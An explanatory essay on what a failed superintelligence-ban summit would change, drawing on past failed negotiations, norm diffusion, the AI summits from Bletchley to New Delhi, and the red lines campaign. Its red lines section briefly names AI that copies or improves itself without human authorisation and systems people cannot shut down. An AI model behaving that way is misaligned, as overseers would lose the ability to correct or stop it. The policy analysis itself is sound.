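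People often remember a failed negotiation because a success followed it, so famous cases also give too hopeful an impression. Suppose that 100 summits fail and agreements follow 20 of them. If historians remember 80% of the failures that led to agreements and 20% of the others, they will remember 16 of each. Half of the remembered failures will have led to agreements, although the true share is one in five. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The four agreements after six failures described here are therefore almost no evidence of how likely the next failed summit is to lead to one.

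How a study sets its time limit also affects which institutions it counts. A ten-year limit would exclude the International Atomic Energy Agency if counted from the vote of December 1946, but include it if counted from the end of the talks in 1949. Participants' recollections may be biased, because diplomats who spent years on a failed negotiation have a reason to believe that it helped bring about something better, while those who opposed it have a reason to call it a waste of time.

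The main difficulty in judging the effects of a failed meeting is that nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Zaidi and Dafoe face this problem with the Baruch Plan, a single case whose outcome they think one large shock could have changed. They therefore rely less on the outcome than on how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions. They conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, and that success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power on both sides or leaders far more worried about an arms race.

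Allan and Roger's *Making the Paris Agreement* addresses the same difficulty by separating long-standing conditions, such as scientific knowledge, from the bargaining just before the agreement. A failed conference may matter at one level but not another. For example, Copenhagen plausibly supplied the method of pledges, but it cannot explain why the United States and China had become more willing to use it by 2014.

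The most convincing evidence that a failed meeting contributed to a later agreement is a specific idea or concession that first appeared at the meeting and reappeared in the agreement. Reykjavik and Copenhagen both provide this evidence. The landmine talks contributed in a different way, since the states that wanted a ban organised themselves at the conference where they failed to get one. The link from the Baruch Plan to the International Atomic Energy Agency is weaker, because the idea of international inspection was already circulating in 1944, before Baruch was involved.

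## What a failed superintelligence summit would change

If governments held a summit on superintelligence in the next two years, it would probably fail in one of two ways. The United States might refuse to sign a ban, or it might sign a declaration too vague to stop anyone. A fair assessment would compare either outcome with holding no summit, because much of what people would credit to the summit or blame on it would have happened anyway.

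### What a failure could leave behind

Scher and colleagues have already written a complete draft treaty, so another expert draft would add little. A draft that governments had argued over would be more useful, because the disputed passages would show what each of them could accept. If China agreed to register its chips but refused foreign inspectors, for example, later negotiators would know where to start. But a draft is worth little until governments want to use it. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, although negotiators had a complete protocol in 2001.

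Legislators could copy parts of the draft treaty into domestic law, starting with its definition of superintelligence. They would not have to wait for other countries, and a law in California alone would cover several of the leading laboratories. An agreed definition would also help officials distinguish superintelligence from "super intelligence", the US government's name for all AI. But negotiators eager for agreement might choose a definition that no system would meet until it was too late to stop, and domestic laws could repeat the mistake. Companies could also move their research to countries without such laws.

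Preparing for a summit by running trial inspections would teach diplomats how to count training compute and give AI engineers experience negotiating inspections, both of which are rare now. A weekend meeting without trials would teach very little. Governments that ran trials would keep the experience whatever their leaders decided, as long as they kept the staff, whom AI companies could pay far more.

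The states that wanted a ban could also carry on as a coalition, as supporters of a landmine ban did. They could not stop American or Chinese laboratories, but they could show that a chip register works. Sceptics would reply that countries with few advanced chips would be testing the register where it is easiest to run.

### How norms spread

A failed summit might strengthen a norm against building superintelligence even if it produced no law. Companies now say openly that they are trying to build it. If enough people came to see that goal as unacceptable, those companies would find it harder to hire engineers and raise money, even where the work remained legal.

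The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how such norms develop in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). First, "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong beliefs about how states should behave, persuade a few governments. Once enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and a "cascade" follows, in which other governments adopt it mainly to look legitimate and belong to the group, even if few of their citizens demand it. Eventually the norm becomes part of law and professional training, and people stop debating it.

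Scientists can promote new norms as well as campaign. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, unofficial expert meetings produced statements on unacceptable AI risks that informed later official talks.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted them. It also matters which states adopt a norm, because it cannot achieve its purpose without certain "critical" states. Support for a landmine ban reached about 60 states, roughly a third, in May 1997. France and Britain, which had produced mines, backed the ban that year, and 122 countries signed the treaty in December.

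A third of the UN's 193 members would be 65 states, but only 24 support the Call for Control or the November Paris declaration, and both texts concern oversight rather than a ban. Even 65 supporters of a ban might not be enough, since 75 states have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons but no nuclear-armed state has joined. For superintelligence, the critical states are the United States and China. A summit would do little for the norm if both ignored it, but could strengthen the norm a lot if one endorsed the aim and rejected only the inspections.

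Human gene editing shows that a norm can make violations risky even without a worldwide treaty. In December 2015 the organisers of an international scientific summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. The Statement on Superintelligence sets much the same conditions for developing superintelligence. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created gene-edited babies. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm did not prevent the experiment, but it contributed to the severe consequences he faced.

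However, gene-edited babies, unlike superintelligence, were not expected to bring military dominance or trillions of dollars. The owners of a working superintelligence might be able to ignore disapproval, so a norm would have to work before one is built, by discouraging the engineers and investors a project needs. The norm might also lead companies to stop using the word "superintelligence" and continue the same work.

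### How a failure could do harm

The most serious risk is that each side would interpret the other's public refusal as a decision to race. In the two-state game described earlier, a government that puts the danger at 20% holds back only if it is at least 44% sure that its rival is holding back too. Suppose it is 50% sure before the summit and would therefore hold back. It thinks that a rival planning to hold back would still reject the text 40% of the time, perhaps because of the inspections, and that a rival planning to race would reject it 90% of the time. After a refusal, its confidence falls to (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 31%, so it races.

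A refusal does less damage if it reveals less about a rival's plans. If a rival planning to hold back would still reject the text 80% of the time, the government's confidence that the rival will hold back falls only to about 47%, and the government still holds back itself. An American refusal would probably reveal less because President Trump has already rejected international control of AI. A Chinese refusal would do more harm because Beijing has been calling for global rules.

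Weak wording could limit what later agreements require. Diplomats like to reuse language that governments have already accepted, so a government that had agreed only to "human control" could cite that phrase for years as the full extent of its commitment. A weak agreement can lead to a strong one, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol, but that convention gave its parties regular meetings at which they could add protocols, which a single declaration would not do.

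A failure could discredit the idea of a ban. Opponents would say that governments had tried to agree on one and found it impossible, and a vote might show that very few states wanted it. However, the idea has little credibility to lose, because governments have never formally negotiated it. Supporters can also reply that only 14 governments favoured a complete ban on landmines when the official talks began.

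The summit would also take time to prepare. If preparations lasted a year, AI agents could handle software tasks about three to eight times as large by the end of it, at the rate the UN's scientific panel reported. Ministers might put off national rules until they knew the result. Companies that expected a ban might rush to finish large training runs before it began, because the draft by Scher and colleagues lets existing models stay in service. If the summit then failed, the world would have the larger models without the ban. The host could reduce this incentive by proposing no exemption for models trained after the summit was announced.

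Whether a failed summit would waste diplomats' time depends on what they would otherwise do. An obvious alternative is to negotiate common testing standards, which many more governments want than a prohibition.

### The afterlife of four AI summits

The first four AI summits show what happens to summit promises when governments and hosts change. None of them tried to ban superintelligence, so the effects of a failed attempt cannot be inferred from them.

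The British government announced the Bletchley summit five weeks after the first protest by PauseAI, a group campaigning for a halt to advanced AI. PauseAI presents this as progress towards its goal, but the pause letter and the extinction statement had also appeared that spring, so nobody can tell how much the protest mattered. The summit's main legacy is the government institutes that test AI models. Britain already had a task force for this work and turned it into an institute at the summit, so British testing would probably have continued anyway. The summit did more to spread the idea to other governments. The United States announced its own institute that week, and a network with ten founding members, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union but not China, first met in November 2024.

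The word "safety" has since disappeared from these bodies' names. Britain now has an AI Security Institute, the United States has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the group is called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The testing has continued. According to Tanner and colleagues, the American centre reached agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. But an executive order in June that set up voluntary early government access to new models put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, and gave the centre's parent agency only a consultative role.

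The institutes probably survived because a government that rejects international control still wants to know what AI models can do. That reason would not apply to inspectors whose only job was to enforce a ban.

At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This is the closest any of the four summits came to a prohibition, although each company chose its own threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published such policies, so the summit's effect is easier to see in Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The companies had agreed to publish by the next summit, and these three did so in early February 2025, as the deadline arrived.

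Companies could easily loosen their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, which is the behavior one would expect given the assurance problem. In September 2025 California passed a law that made some of the practice compulsory by requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Companies' existing policies made the law easier to write, but the state had been debating AI safety bills since before the Seoul summit, so the summit was at most a partial cause.

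Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union also agreed at Seoul to work on shared risk thresholds in time for the next summit, but the Paris declaration of February 2025 contained none. France, the host, had other priorities. PauseAI notes that France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and made safety one of five tracks.

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign that declaration, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. American officials did not explain their decision in detail, but Vice-President J. D. Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Although Britain's stated concerns differed from Vance's, some observers suspected it of simply following Washington.

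Trump had already revoked President Biden's AI order on taking office three weeks before the summit, so the summit did not cause the American refusal. There is also little sign that the refusal set off a race, because American companies had announced enormous investments in January and Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion for AI in France. The summit's more direct results were modest, such as ROOST, a collection of open-source online safety tools.

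The New Delhi summit of February 2026 moved further from restraint. According to Bello's *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (2026), the organisers expected to produce a plan for a publicly funded international research centre, a network to help developing countries evaluate AI, and more than 200 specialised models trained on Indian data. Of these, the evaluation network depended most on the summit, because India had already been building its own models and had set up a safety institute a year earlier. The American delegation warned against centralised control of AI, according to The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026). The United States and China both endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration, which is some evidence that governments more readily sign texts that commit them to less.

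### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly opened, the journalist Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable" prohibitions with strong enforcement. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Two nonprofits, CeSIA and The Future Society, manage the campaign.

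The campaign gives examples of possible red lines but does not endorse any in particular. One would prohibit AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation, which overlaps with a ban on recursive self-improvement. Another would prohibit developing any system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it. Supporters of a superintelligence ban could see that as their own proposal, reworded.

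The campaign suggested several routes to an agreement. With less than a month left, none has led to treaty negotiations.

| Suggested step | What has happened |
|---|---|
| A group of countries promotes red lines in the G7, G20 and BRICS | G7 leaders discussed child safety, supply chains and incident sharing in June 2026 |
| The UN's scientific panel describes red lines that inspectors could verify | The panel declined to recommend policies; its planned briefs cover other subjects |
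| Governments endorse the first red lines in New Delhi | The campaign reports a workshop there but no endorsement |
| The UN's Geneva Dialogue lists red lines in its outcome | The co-chairs' four areas of agreement do not include them |
| A UN resolution or a group of ministers opens the way to treaty talks | No such talks have begun |

The campaign has reached diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries. It reports that the same six dangers came up independently at each workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the campaign convened the workshops and probably attracted people who already shared its concerns.

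The phrase "red lines" now appears in official speeches with a different meaning. António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities at the Geneva Dialogue in July, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He applied the term to human rights and to the principle that people must make the important decisions in courts, hospitals and policing. Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights group, had asked the co-chairs to include red lines in the outcome, with examples such as biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing. A government could accept all of these limits and still allow a company to build superintelligence.

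*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the summary from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists areas of agreement that cover AI's promise, unequal access, human rights and international cooperation. The phrase does not appear in them, even in that sense.

The November Paris declaration also avoids the phrase, but the text on Government.nl comes closer to the campaign's concerns by listing weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control as risks. This overlap does not show that the campaign influenced the declaration, because the UK government had already recorded in 2023 that participants at Bletchley considered misuse and loss of control especially pressing. The declaration lists the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control among its foundations, but not the red lines campaign.

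Guterres set a new deadline on 23 November, when he asked governments at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. Governments could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He repeated the appeal to the Security Council the next day. His deadline is almost a year later than the red lines campaign's, and he asks for oversight instead of prohibitions. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

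The campaign for a red lines treaty will almost certainly miss its deadline, but the harm so far looks small. No government has publicly refused a treaty, because none has proposed one, and the organisers can set another date. A failed summit of national leaders would attract far more attention, so the campaign is only a limited guide to the harm such a failure might do.

### Designing a summit that can fail safely

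A host could limit the damage from a failed summit by deciding beforehand which work should continue after it. The easiest part to save is the technical annexes, which could explain how to count training compute, what a chip register should contain and how to report an incident. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a framework agreement with annexes that governments can negotiate separately, instead of another declaration. Countries could then adopt the chip register even if they could not agree on a definition of superintelligence.

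The host should promise at the outset to publish the latest text on the final day, with the disputed passages marked. Publication should not need anyone's consent, because the negotiators on biological weapons could not agree on a report of their work. Governments could leave out details that would help a secret project avoid detection. The host could also invite any government that refused the text to publish its reasons, because an objection to the proposed inspections would alarm a rival much less than an unexplained refusal.

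The summit would also need a working group whose mandate and budget would continue even if the summit failed. The AI summits have no permanent secretariat, which helps explain why France could drop the work on thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

A good precedent for such a group is the Group of Scientific Experts, which a disarmament committee in Geneva set up in 1976 to work out how countries could jointly detect underground nuclear explosions. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain broke off their test-ban talks in 1980, but the experts kept meeting and ran large trials of a seismic network in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Their work became the basis for the monitoring system of the 1996 test-ban treaty. That treaty has never entered into force, yet its stations have detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

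A similar group for AI could test ways to count chips and check training runs. The existing network of testing institutes has much of the expertise, but China was not a founding member, so the group would need Chinese members from the start. It could report to the next UN Dialogue, scheduled for 3–4 May 2027 in New York according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue.

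The parties should also agree in advance on which events would require them to meet again. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. Governments would then have little time to argue about whether to meet, so they could commit beforehand to reconvene within two weeks if AI agents broke into another organisation's computers on their own, or if evaluators found that a model could run an AI research programme without people. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would have met the first condition, but the United States and China did not agree to open a channel for AI incidents until late September.

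Forethought's trigger would start a pause in AI development, so a false alarm could be expensive. A trigger that only required a meeting could be much more sensitive, since a mistake would take up only a few days. Any five parties should be able to call the meeting, because a consensus rule would let the country responsible for an incident block it. Regular meetings would still be necessary for dangers that build up without a dramatic event. Bello recommends holding AI summits more than once a year, because annual meetings may not keep up with AI development.

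These arrangements would also make it easier to refuse a ban, because a president who knows that a working group will continue can leave without signing and say that the process is going well. The host should therefore settle the working group and the triggers in a separate agreement before the leaders arrive. That way nobody can present them as the summit's achievement, and each leader still has to give a public answer on the ban.
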